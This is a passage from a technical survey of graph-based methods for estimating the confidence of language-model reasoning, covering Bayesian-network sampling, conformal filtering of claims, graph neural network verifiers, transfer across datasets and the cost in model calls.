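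In the easiest test, the model receives the correct steps and only has to add the edges. In the hardest, it builds the whole graph from the question and a set of paragraphs, some of them irrelevant. The table's results are in percent. Edge F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of true edges that the model finds. The last column gives the share of true edges the model recovers when it builds the whole graph. An edge also counts as recovered if the model connects its two steps by a path through extra steps.

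| Model | Edge F1, steps given | Exact graph, steps given | Edges recovered from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.5 | 96.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 89.0 |

Good models can therefore connect steps almost perfectly when they are given the steps. Building the graph from scratch is much harder, especially for questions that need more lookups. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% of the edges for questions with two lookups but only 34% for those with four, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 92% to 81%.

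Edge recovery was also worse where separate lines of reasoning meet. On three-lookup questions, Qwen3-32B found 84% of the steps with or without such a junction, but it recovered 48% of the edges in graphs with a junction and 69% in graphs without one. This is a problem for confidence estimation because dependency edges add information at junctions, whereas in a single line of reasoning they are the same as the order edges.

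Some of the errors come from the prompt. The small models copied the example graph meant to show the output format, which left nearly half of their graphs with disconnected steps. When the example used neutral placeholder names and included an explicit link to the final question, edge F1 rose from 80.9% to 90.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 79.7% to 92.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages for graphs built from scratch also depend on how strictly the researchers match a model's sub-questions to the correct ones, though the ranking of the models is more stable.

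There is less evidence for mathematics. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs for competition problems with hand-drawn ones. GPT-4o's graphs differed from the hand-drawn ones by an average of 1.8 edits, and all ten met the requirements of the paper's filtering method. Llama-3.1-70B's graphs differed by an average of 10.7 edits, and only four of the ten met the requirements. GPT-4o also struggled with solutions with many claims.

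### Sampling each step given its premises

*Diagnostic Analysis* uses its graphs to compute confidence with a *Bayesian network*, a probability model in which each node depends only on its direct premises. The method, Sampled BN, asks the model each sub-question ten times. If a sub-question depends on others, Sampled BN asks it ten times for every combination of answers they received. The shares of the replies serve as probabilities, and the confidence in a final answer $y$ is

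$$C_{\text{BN}}(y)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\prod_v \hat p\bigl(a_v\mid \mathbf a_{\text{pa}(v)}\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every combination $\mathbf a$ of sampled answers that ends in $y$, and $\text{pa}(v)$ stands for the direct premises of node $v$.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The model names Ann as the director in eight of ten samples and Bob in two. Given Ann, it answers Oslo nine times and Bergen once. Given Bob, it answers Oslo and Bergen five times each. The confidence in Oslo is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the confidence in Bergen is 0.18.

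The product for Ann and Oslo alone would be 0.72. The other 0.10 comes from samples that reach Oslo through Bob, so Sampled BN allows for a right answer after a wrong step. It also gives rival answers scores that add up to 1. But like self-consistency, it can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every sample.

The table compares Sampled BN with self-consistency among ten chains. All values are percentages. The second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, also has questions that combine several facts. Sampled BN used the correct sub-questions and edges throughout.

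| Model and dataset | AUROC, Sampled BN | AUROC, self-consistency | ECE, Sampled BN | ECE, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MuSiQue | 79.5 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 75.6 | 77.6 | 31.1 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2Wiki | 70.6 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2Wiki | 61.1 | 72.3 | 15.2 | 11.8 |

Sampled BN ranked answers better in only one of the four cases. The 2.9-point gain there is statistically significant, but Sampled BN drew about four times as many samples. It also lost its advantage on the longest questions, which required four lookups. On these, Llama's answers were right 39% of the time with Sampled BN and 50% with a plain vote. A wrong intermediate answer becomes a premise for later steps, so an early mistake can affect the whole calculation.

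Part of the poor calibration comes from estimating probabilities from ten samples, which often yields exactly 0 or 1. Adding one imaginary count to every possible answer reduced ECE for Llama on MuSiQue from 20.6% to 14.7%, below self-consistency's ECE. AUROC barely changed, at 79.0%. Self-consistency did not get this correction, so the calibration results don't show which method is better.

To test the effect of wrong edges, the researchers replaced the correct edges with Llama's own predictions. On 446 questions where the predicted graph was valid but not exact, AUROC fell from 75.5% to 73.8%, and the word overlap of the answers fell from 65.7% to 59.9%. Just showing the model the graph in a prompt made it less sensitive to these errors but gave no better ranking than self-consistency.

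Sampled BN can also indicate where an answer went wrong. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong step in 70% of cases. These graphs have only a few steps, so picking one at random would often succeed too, but the paper doesn't report how often.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) carries uncertainty from step to step without a fixed dependency graph. Its method, ARES, judges each step using only earlier claims it has accepted as sound, and it accepts an uncertain claim with probability equal to that claim's estimated soundness. Suppose ARES accepts step 2 with probability 0.6, and step 3 follows with probability 0.9 with step 2 and 0.2 without it. The estimated soundness of step 3 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Filtering claims this way prevents a false claim from making later steps look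 well supported, provided that ARES identifies it as false.

### Filtering claims with a guaranteed error rate

Dependencies are also useful for deleting doubtful parts of a solution. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a known average error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024 by scoring each claim in a response separately and removing the risky ones. In a mathematical solution, this can delete an equation but keep a step that refers to it.

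Rubin-Toles and colleagues require the claims they keep to be *coherently factual*, meaning that each must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4 splits a solution into claims, and GPT-4o produces the dependency graph. A claim is scored as less risky when more of five alternative solutions contain it. In the version that kept the most claims at strict settings, the risk score gives equal weight to the claim's own risk and the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

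The filter works in two passes. Suppose a model puts Henry's first stop at mile 20, with a risk of 0.1, and his second at mile 35, with a risk of 0.6. It concludes that the stops are 15 miles apart, with a risk of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, the first pass removes the claim about mile 35, and the second removes the conclusion because it depends on that claim. Filtering each claim separately would have kept the wrong answer, 15.

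To set the threshold, the researchers take labelled calibration questions and find the lowest risk level at which an error enters each filtered solution. With 50 questions and a permitted error rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the threshold has to stay below the fifth-lowest of these levels. If there are no ties, four of the 50 filtered solutions then contain an error. For a new question and $n$ calibration questions, the guarantee is

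$$1-\alpha\le P(\text{filtered solution is coherently factual})\le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower bound needs *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so a threshold set on school mathematics carries no guarantee for legal arguments. The lower bound holds even if the graphs are wrong, because bad graphs produce more errors during calibration and force a stricter threshold. The upper bound also requires suitable graphs and assumes that every original solution contains an error.

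The guarantee depends on correct labels, however. People can check each filtered solution directly, or save work by labelling single claims and relying on the graph to combine those labels. If the graph is wrong, the second method can produce wrong labels. On MATH, thresholds set with the second method still met both bounds when people checked the filtered solutions directly.

On that dataset, the method kept close to 80% of claims at a factuality level of 90%. It generally kept fewer claims when it used the order of the steps instead of the dependency graph. Step order did better on FELM, a collection of reasoning and factual problems whose solutions seem closer to single lines of reasoning.

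The filtered solutions can also improve the model's next attempt. When GPT received a solution filtered at $\alpha=0.05$ and had to complete it, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With claims filtered separately, it fell only to 26%.

Stricter guarantees can leave very little text. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) tested the filter on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81% had no errors, so keeping every claim would already give 81% factuality. At a target of 97%, the original method kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution.

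The figure is low partly because the original filter measures a claim's risk by how often the claim recurs when the model solves the problem again. In one solution, all twelve claims were correct, but the filter removed them all because they used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely chose in its other attempts. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead learn a risk score from 30 features, including a claim's position and its links in the graph, and that version kept nine of the twelve.

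At the 97% target, learned scores raised the average number of claims kept from 0.73 to 1.76, though factuality fell up to half a point short of the target. The gains were less consistent on FELM, where the original score kept more claims at some settings. Risk scores learned without the graph did worse than the original graph method, which suggests the dependencies were useful here.

A filter can also work while the model is still writing. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) stop the solution when a score for the graph so far exceeds the threshold. Their guarantee requires a score that never falls as the graph grows, so they add a penalty for every new claim. At a target of 90%, the method kept 35% of claims on MATH and 27% on GSM8K. A doubtful claim can end the solution early even if the answer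 doesn't depend on that claim.

A second guarantee is for users who would rather keep some errors than lose correct steps. It ensures that, on average, 90% of outputs contain every correct claim from the full solution, but the method then removes only 7% of claims on MATH and 4% on GSM8K.

In a further test, the model used the stopping rule to decide when to rethink. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this corrected 43% of wrong answers and made 16% of right answers wrong. The paper reports the difference, 27 points, as a gain, but the two percentages apply to different groups of answers. Overall accuracy would have fallen if the model had started with more than about 73% of its answers right. The paper also describes its reference answers as the result of "randomized rethinking", so it is unclear how closely these figures reflect real correctness.

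### What the guarantee means for one answer

A 90% guarantee applies to whatever text remains after filtering, and an empty solution counts as free of errors, so the guarantee doesn't mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right. In the MATH experiments at $\alpha=0.1$, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. Many of the others must have had their answer filtered out or never reached one.

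The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and their filtered solutions never contain an error, while filtered solutions to the other 20% contain errors half the time. Overall, 90% of filtered solutions are error-free, but for a hard question the chance is only 50%. The stated level is the same for every question, so it can't be used to rank one answer above another.

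The underlying risk scores could be used to score the final answer. The filter keeps an answer only if its own risk and the risks of all its ancestors are at or below the threshold. The lowest threshold that keeps the answer is therefore the highest of these risks. Under this weakest-link rule, four necessary steps with a risk of 0.1 each would give the answer a risk of 0.1, whereas the product rule gives a 0.34 chance that at least one of them is wrong.

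The weakest-link score doesn't fall just because a model splits its work into more steps, but it ignores how small risks add up. Comparing its AUROC with that of self-consistency would show whether it is useful for individual answers. The conformal papers don't answer that question because they measure error rates and how many claims remain.

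## Training a model on reasoning graphs to predict correctness

PathWeight's formula multiplies step counts, so it favours answers whose chains share steps, whether or not shared steps are that strong a sign of correctness. A trained scorer instead learns its weights from examples. Researchers collect reasoning chains, mark each final answer as right or wrong, and train a small network to predict the marks. The network can learn patterns that nobody would think to write into a formula, but it can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark or model, so researchers need to test it on data unlike its training examples.

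### How a graph attention network gives a probability

A *graph neural network* starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as an embedding of the step's text. In a *graph attention network*, each node then replaces its list with a weighted average of its own list and those of the nodes that point to it:

$$h_i'=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ji}\,W h_j\Bigr)$$

$N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The attention weights $\alpha_{ji}$ add up to 1, and the network computes them from nodes $i$ and $j$ and usually the type of edge between them. Katz centrality in CenConf also passes values along edges, but it multiplies them by the same fixed fraction on every edge.

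In the three-step solution to Henry's problem, dependency edges run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Suppose each step has a single number (0.1, 0.7 and 0.2), where high values are typical of failed chains. If the update for step 3 weights its own value by 0.5, step 1's by 0.2 and step 2's by 0.3, its new value is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.21 = 0.33, leaving out $W$ and $\sigma$. Steps 1 and 2 keep their values because they have no incoming edges. A second round would bring in information from two edges away.

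*Pooling* then combines the nodes, usually by averaging them, which here gives 0.38. A final layer turns this result into a probability that the answer is right. Averaging gives every node the same weight, so in a chain of several hundred steps, a single error that makes the answer wrong may have little effect on the result.

### Turning one long chain into a graph

*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) applies such a network to the long chains that reasoning models write, which often include backtracking and self-checking. LCoT-GV scores each chain separately, so it doesn't use agreement between samples. It starts a new step at any of eight common keywords, such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait". Each step becomes a node, initially represented by an embedding of its text.

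To add edges for each new step, the program collects possible parents: the last 30 steps on the current branch, earlier steps where that branch forks, and all steps that have no children yet. An NLI model then compares the new step with each candidate, using up to five steps from the candidate's branch as context. The new step gets entailment edges from the three candidates with the highest entailment scores and contradiction edges from the two with the highest contradiction scores, but only where the score exceeds 0.7.

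An entailment edge is only a rough substitute for a dependency edge, because earlier text can support a step that the model reached in another way. Contradiction edges are also ambiguous, because they can mark either an error or a successful correction, as when a model places Henry's second stop at mile 35 and then writes "Wait, it's mile 45".

Jaulmes and Alam collected 8,000 reasoning chains from three open models, with 2,000 each on problems from MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Half of the chains ended in a correct answer. Programs checked the multiple-choice letters and mathematical expressions and ran the code. The training labels cover only final answers, so a chain in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct.

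The main competing method is LCoT2Tree, from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It uses a large language model to arrange the steps in a tree, then trains a graph attention network on structural features such as depth, number of children and tokens written so far. The network is not given the text. The table shows the percentage of chains that each method classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

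| Model and method | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), length only | 74.1 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), LCoT2Tree | 80.8 | 70.4 | 82.2 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), LCoT-GV | 69.9 | 76.8 | 88.8 | 65.4 | 75.2 |
| QwQ-32B, length only | 75.8 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 58.0 | 68.6 |
| QwQ-32B, LCoT2Tree | 77.6 | 68.6 | 80.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
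| QwQ-32B, LCoT-GV | 70.6 | 79.9 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 77.9 |

Jaulmes and Alam report that LCoT-GV beats LCoT2Tree by an average of 1.9 points, but their average for LCoT2Tree includes a fifth, pooled dataset. On the four benchmarks in the table, the lead is 1.0 point. The LCoT2Tree figures also come from the earlier paper, which used different chains. With only about 133 test chains for each combination of model and benchmark, a single LCoT-GV result has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the average lead is weak evidence that LCoT-GV is better.

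LCoT-GV does better on GPQA and LiveCodeBench and worse on MATH. Jaulmes and Alam suggest that code and science are closer to ordinary language, which suits the NLI model. I suspect that repeated questions also contribute. The LiveCodeBench version that Jiang and colleagues used has only 167 problems, so 2,000 chains would mean about twelve per problem, and GPQA's main set has 448 questions. If chains for the same problem appear in both the training and test sets, a network that is given the text can recognise the problem and base its prediction on whether the other chains were correct. MATH and MMLU-Pro have thousands of questions, which makes this shortcut less useful. The paper doesn't mention keeping each problem's chains together when splitting the data.

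The paper reports accuracy but not AUROC or calibration. Because the predictor was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong chains, its output needs adjusting for the language model's actual accuracy. An output of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3. If the language model is right 90% of the time, those odds should be multiplied by nine, which gives a probability of 0.95.

### Comparison with methods that read the text

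LCoT-GV's ablations suggest that most of its information comes from the text. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the embeddings with structural features, such as the number of parents and children, average accuracy fell from 75–78% to 53–55%, well below the accuracy from length alone. Removing the contradiction edges lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Jaulmes and Alam didn't remove all the edges or compare LCoT-GV with a verifier given the chain as plain text, so we don't know whether the graph improves on the text alone.

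In the closest comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained text encoders, sequence models and graph networks to predict correctness, using 347,496 chains from six open models. Text encoders had the best AUROC, at 67.2%. Models that used structure had the best ECE, at 14.8%, but more complex designs did not reliably beat simpler sequential ones. The AUROC result, which favours plain text, matters more because rescaling can improve ECE. However, the graph networks used the reasoning model's internal activations, so this is not a direct test of LCoT-GV.

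The structure of a reasoning graph, without any text, carries some information about whether the answer is correct. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to label the relation between every pair of steps, for example as inference, background knowledge or repetition. They merged repeated steps and trained a graph attention network on the resulting graphs. On GPQA chains from three models, the network predicted correctness with 65% to 71% accuracy, compared with 58% to 66% for chain length and 63% to 68% for LCoT2Tree.

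The same graphs were little help in finding false statements. A related network correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of hallucinated ones. This makes sense because redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, while a false step can occupy the same place in the graph as a true one.

Jiang and colleagues also compared LCoT2Tree with reward models, which read a solution and score its quality. Each method had to pick the best of ten chains for each difficult LiveCodeBench problem. With the distilled DeepSeek model, LCoT2Tree's choice was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% and 55.4% for two reward models. But LCoT2Tree was trained on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, and one of the reward models was built for mathematics.

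On difficult MATH problems, the reasoning chain that LCoT2Tree scored highest was correct 66.0% of the time, far below the 80.4% for an unweighted vote. Weighting the votes by LCoT2Tree's scores raised accuracy to 82.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 problems, so the weighted vote probably got only two more problems right than the unweighted vote. With QwQ-32B, weighting made no difference.

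### Scoring steps by what correct solutions share

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* uses learning to find doubtful steps rather than doubtful answers. Its method, Stepwise Confidence Attribution (SCA), samples 20 solutions per question and assigns high confidence to steps that match what the correct solutions have in common.

The theory behind it is the *information bottleneck*, which looks for a compressed version $Z$ of some data $X$ that still predicts a target $Y$:

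$$\min_Z\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. In SCA, $X$ is a reasoning chain, $Z$ is a selection of its steps and $Y$ is correctness. For Henry's problem, a good selection would keep the positions of the two stops and drop a remark such as "let me read the question again".

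Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so SCA has two approximations. *NIBS*, the version without graphs, compares a step $t$ with the steps of every correct solution $S$. One variant takes the closest match in each solution and averages the results:

$$c(t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal S_{\text{correct}}}\max_{t'\in S}\text{sim}(t,t')$$

A correct step can get low confidence if it comes from an unusual solution. Suppose that one of three correct solutions places Henry's second stop at mile 45, and the other two calculate 60 − 20 − 15. If the closest matches to the mile-45 step in the three solutions have similarities of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, its confidence is 0.47.

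*GIBS* uses graphs like Topo-UQ's, with intermediate results as nodes and sub-questions on the edges. It finds the largest part that a chain's graph shares with each correct graph. A step's training target is the fraction of correct graphs whose shared part contains it, so steps on unusual routes still have low targets. A graph network is trained on 2,000 graphs to predict these targets from the steps' text and connections.

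The training objective combines the error in these predictions with a term that pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Deriving the objective strictly from the compression formula would reverse the sign of that term and add a penalty for keeping steps, so the information bottleneck inspired GIBS but does not describe it exactly.

The table gives AUROC for individual steps instead of final answers. GPT-4o judged which steps were correct. Each NIBS figure is for the best of four variants.

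| Model | GSM8K: NIBS / GIBS | MoreHopQA (multi-step facts): NIBS / GIBS | MATH: NIBS / GIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0 / 69.1 | 51.2 / 64.7 | 51.7 / 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 74.5 / 72.9 | 66.6 / 80.8 | 54.1 / 58.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 66.0 / 78.9 | 58.0 / 66.2 | 61.2 / 69.5 |

GIBS performs best in seven of nine cases, with its most consistent gains on MoreHopQA, but it ranks steps on MATH poorly for two of the models. In all nine cases, it has a higher ECE than the NIBS variant that takes the closest NLI match, perhaps because training pushes GIBS's scores to the extremes.

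The result reverses on PRM800K, a set of GPT-4 solutions to mathematics problems with each step labelled by people. The best NIBS variant reached 81.8%, while GIBS reached only 65.6%. The solutions were ordinary text, so the researchers gave GIBS a simple chain linking each step to the next. GIBS therefore seems to need a model that outputs the dependencies between its steps in a fixed format.

With Phi-4-reasoning, removing the part of the graph network that passes information between steps lowered AUROC from 78.9% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 69.5% to 59.6% on MATH, but only from 66.2% to 64.8% on MoreHopQA. Most of the lead over NIBS on MoreHopQA therefore remains without that part, though the training targets still come from matching graphs.

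### When SCA needs to know the right answer

NIBS requires labels showing which sampled solutions are correct whenever it scores a step. This is acceptable for diagnosing errors on a benchmark, but a user with a new question usually doesn't have the answer. GIBS needs correct solutions only during training.

The researchers also tried building the GIBS targets without answer labels, by treating the majority answer as correct. On MoreHopQA, AUROC fell from 80.8% to 78.4% for the DeepSeek model and barely changed for Phi-4-reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 64.7% to 57.3%, because only about 28% of its majority answers were correct. This substitute reintroduces a weakness of majority voting, since a mistake that most chains share becomes part of the standard for judging steps.

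People identified the wrong step in 50 incorrect MoreHopQA solutions from each of two models. That step had the lowest GIBS score in 30 of the 50 solutions from Phi-4-reasoning and 40 of the 50 from the DeepSeek model. Showing a model its low-confidence steps also helped it correct wrong answers, raising the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with only telling it the answer was wrong. That test included only answers known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often the same feedback would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. SCA doesn't score the final answer, and its step-level AUROC can't be compared with that of self-consistency.

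### Transfer to new datasets and models

LCoT-GV was tested only on four benchmarks and three models that all appear in its training data, so its results don't show how well it transfers to new ones. The clearest figures on transfer come from Li and colleagues, whose graph network uses whole responses as nodes and doesn't use their text. They trained it on Llama 3's answers to TriviaQA, then tested it on other datasets and on Vicuna, an older open model. They did the same with APRICOT, a trained scorer that uses the text. The table compares AUROC after this transfer with AUROC after training on the same kind of data as the test. The last column gives the AUROC of an untrained graph score from Lin and colleagues.

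| Test data | Graph network, same data | Graph network, transferred | APRICOT, same data | APRICOT, transferred | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CoQA | 77 | 77 | 75 | 59 | 76 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 73 | 66 | 66 | 54 | 67 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 82 | 81 | 78 | 76 | 79 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 75 | 73 | 74 | 59 | 70 |

On new datasets, the graph network keeps most of its AUROC, while APRICOT's falls substantially. This suggests that patterns of agreement transfer better than patterns in the text, so LCoT-GV may transfer poorly. But the transferred network is only slightly better than the untrained score on Vicuna's answers, and no better on TruthfulQA. Even on TriviaQA, the network needs 500 training examples to match the untrained score's AUROC of 84%. Calibration transfers less well than ranking. ECE rises from 1.3% to 7.7% on CoQA and from 3.7% to 16% on TruthfulQA.

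Graphs of reasoning steps may transfer less well than graphs of responses, because their shape depends heavily on the model and the task. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a tree alone which of two models had written the chain. For the distilled DeepSeek model and Grok-3-mini, it was right 93% of the time on MATH and 99% on GPQA. Some of this accuracy may come from how the chains were split, since they used a longer list of keywords for Grok's. A similar classifier identified which of two benchmarks a chain came from with an average accuracy of 84%, using the same keywords for both.

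Direct tests on new tasks give mixed results. After training on Phi-4-reasoning's MoreHopQA solutions, GIBS ranked the steps in that model's MATH solutions better than NIBS did. The researchers did not test GIBS on a model absent from its training data. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on ten datasets and tested on six others, and their best AUROC was only 67.2%, even though the reasoning model stayed the same.

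*Playing Psychic* (2026) trained classifiers on reasoning chains for easier programming problems and tested them on harder ones. The patterns they learned carried over for DeepSeek-R1 but became somewhat less reliable for QwQ. Transfer is also a problem for classifiers that use a model's internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier on graphs of that computation and found that the signs of an error differed strongly between task types.

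### Checking steps in order without training

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no training, so it avoids the problem of transfer. A language model checks each step after the steps it depends on, using the premises that have already passed, and stops at the first error. The method returns a verdict and the location of any error, but not a confidence score.

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B checked a triangle of additions in which each number is the sum of two numbers in the row above. With eight starting numbers, its F1 score was 98.1% when it checked each addition separately and 49.5% when it checked the whole triangle at once. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy in finding the first error. Each addition already includes the two numbers being added, so the gain comes from splitting up the work, not from supplying premises along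 the graph's edges.

For ordinary mathematical solutions, the method checks whole paragraphs and shows the model all the earlier ones, so the graph is a chain whose edges record only the order of the paragraphs. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's F1 from 60.7% to 75.2%. PARC, which first tries to extract the premises of each step, reached 66.5%. Neither experiment shows a benefit from dependency edges, and the comparison with PARC suggests that unreliable extraction can hurt performance.

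Fang and colleagues describe their method as better than trained step verifiers, but the results depend on the benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method scored 42.9% on olympiad problems, compared with 24.8% for the best trained verifier they list. On GSM8K, a different trained verifier scored higher than their method, 70.8% to 58.0%.

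## What the methods cost in samples and model calls

Self-consistency and PathWeight can start from the same ten chains. Self-consistency then only counts answers, while PathWeight needs a second model to find matching steps, which takes up to about 500 calls. The table lists the samples and model calls needed to score one question at typical settings.

| Method | Samples | Extra model calls | Token probabilities | Labelled data | Score belongs to |
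|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 10 | none | no | none | answer |
| P(true) | 1 | 1 | yes | none, or a few examples | answer |
| Verbalized distribution | 1 or 5 | NLI to group answers, if 5 | no | none | answer |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | NLI on up to 45 pairs of answers | optional | none | question |
| CenConf, PathConv, PathWeight | 10 | about 495 to a judge model | no | none | answer |
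| Topo-UQ | 10 graphs | about 7 calls build each graph | no | none | question |
| GUT | 10 | NLI on up to 1,361 pairs of steps | yes | none | question |
| GRUET | 14 per turn | NLI and code embeddings | yes | none | turn or run |
| GRAPHEVAL | 20 | GPT-4o splits chains into facts | no | none | question |
| MGRS | 8 | checking, comparing and rewriting chains | yes | none | answer |
| Sampled BN | 10 per sub-question and set of premises | building the graph | no | none | answer |
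| Conformal filter | 1, plus 5 alternatives | splitting claims, building the graph | no | about 50 solutions | filtered text |
| LCoT-GV | 1 | NLI on 30 or more pairs per step | no | under 8,000 chains | answer |
| GIBS | 1 graph | none | no | 2,000 graphs | step |

Some of the sample counts are much lower than the number of model calls. Topo-UQ makes one call per graph to list the sub-questions, one to answer each of them and one to link the answers. With five sub-questions, ten graphs take 70 calls, though many of the replies are short. Sampled BN needs 30 calls for the example with two possible film directors: ten to name the director and ten more for the birthplace of each. GRUET samples 560 continuations for an agent that runs for 40 turns.

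Wang and Zhang rate the cost of the route scores and semantic entropy as "medium", which is reasonable for the samples but not for the matching.

### Matching steps across chains

Zhang and colleagues give the judge one step and the whole of another chain. With $K$ chains of $S$ steps, each of the $KS$ steps needs a call for each of the other $K-1$ chains:

$$\text{judge calls}=K(K-1)S$$

Ten chains averaging 5.5 steps take 10 × 9 × 5.5 = 495 calls. Checking each pair of chains in only one direction halves this to about 248, but assumes the judge would give the same result in both directions.

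An NLI model compares two steps at a time, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the chain length:

$$\text{pairs of steps}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}S^2$$

That gives 1,361 pairs, or 2,723 comparisons if the model tests entailment in both directions. Each comparison takes little compute because GUT's NLI model has 0.35 billion parameters, while the judge used in route scoring has 8 billion.

Liang and colleagues put GUT's worst case at $KS(K-1)(S-1)/4$, or about 557 comparisons for these chains, but their printed procedure can need more. If no steps match, it compares each new step with every step of every earlier chain, for a total of 1,361 comparisons. If every step matches on its first comparison, it needs about 50.

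| Chains | Steps per chain | Judge calls | Pairs of steps for NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 33 | 91 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 110 | 303 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 495 | 1,361 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2,090 | 5,748 |
| 10 | 50 | 4,500 | 112,500 |
| 10 | 300 | 27,000 | 4,050,000 |

The last row is realistic for current reasoning models. Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per sample, while GUT's limit on MATH-500 was 1,536. The judge calls also get longer, because each one contains a whole chain. At 40 tokens per step, the judge would read about 330 million tokens over 27,000 calls. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) gives a price of $0.25 per million tokens for GPT-5 mini, so scoring a single question would cost about $80. NLI would be cheaper but slow. At 1,000 comparisons a second, testing four million pairs in both directions would take more than two hours.

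Matching every step with every other is impractical for long traces. LCoT-GV stays practical because it works on one chain and compares each step mainly with the 30 before it. A 300-step chain needs about 9,000 comparisons, plus those with forks and with steps that have no children. A method that uses several long chains could first summarise each one in a few steps, but the summary might leave out the step that contains the error.

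### Counting paths through the graph

Once the graph exists, most of the scores take very little computation. In a DAG, a program can visit the nodes in order, so that it reaches every node after the nodes that point to it. For PathWeight, it starts with a value of 1 at the question and computes

$$N(v)=w(v)\sum_{u\to v}N(u)$$

where $w(v)$ is the node's weight, or 1 for an answer. The value at an answer is the total score of all paths that lead to it. With every weight set to 1, it is the number of paths.

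The program uses each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, even if the number of paths is very large. Suppose a graph has ten levels of two nodes between the question and the answer, and each node leads to both nodes on the next level. The graph has 1,024 paths but only 40 edges.

This shortcut fails when the graph has loops. A simple path can't visit a node twice, so the program has to store which nodes each partial path has used, rather than just one number per node. Every known exact method for counting simple paths in general graphs can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. PathConv has this problem because its equivalence edges run both ways. PathWeight avoids it by merging the matching steps, if the merged graph has no loops.

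PathConv's random walks stop after a fixed number of moves to limit computation. Raising the limit from 12 to 20 moves lowered ECE from 15.8% to 12.6% but barely changed AUROC, which went from 83.5% to 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues kept the limit at 12 for efficiency.

CenConf avoids listing paths by solving one linear equation per node, which is quick for a graph of about 60 nodes. Exact graph edit distance is also intractable in general, but Topo-UQ matches nodes and edges separately using the Hungarian algorithm, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes or edges.

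### More votes for the same money

The table adds costs to PathWeight's results for Llama on MATH-500. The last column estimates how many self-consistency chains a user could buy for the same money.

| Chains | PathWeight AUROC | PathWeight ECE | Judge calls | Votes for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.1 | 16.2 | 33 | 4 |
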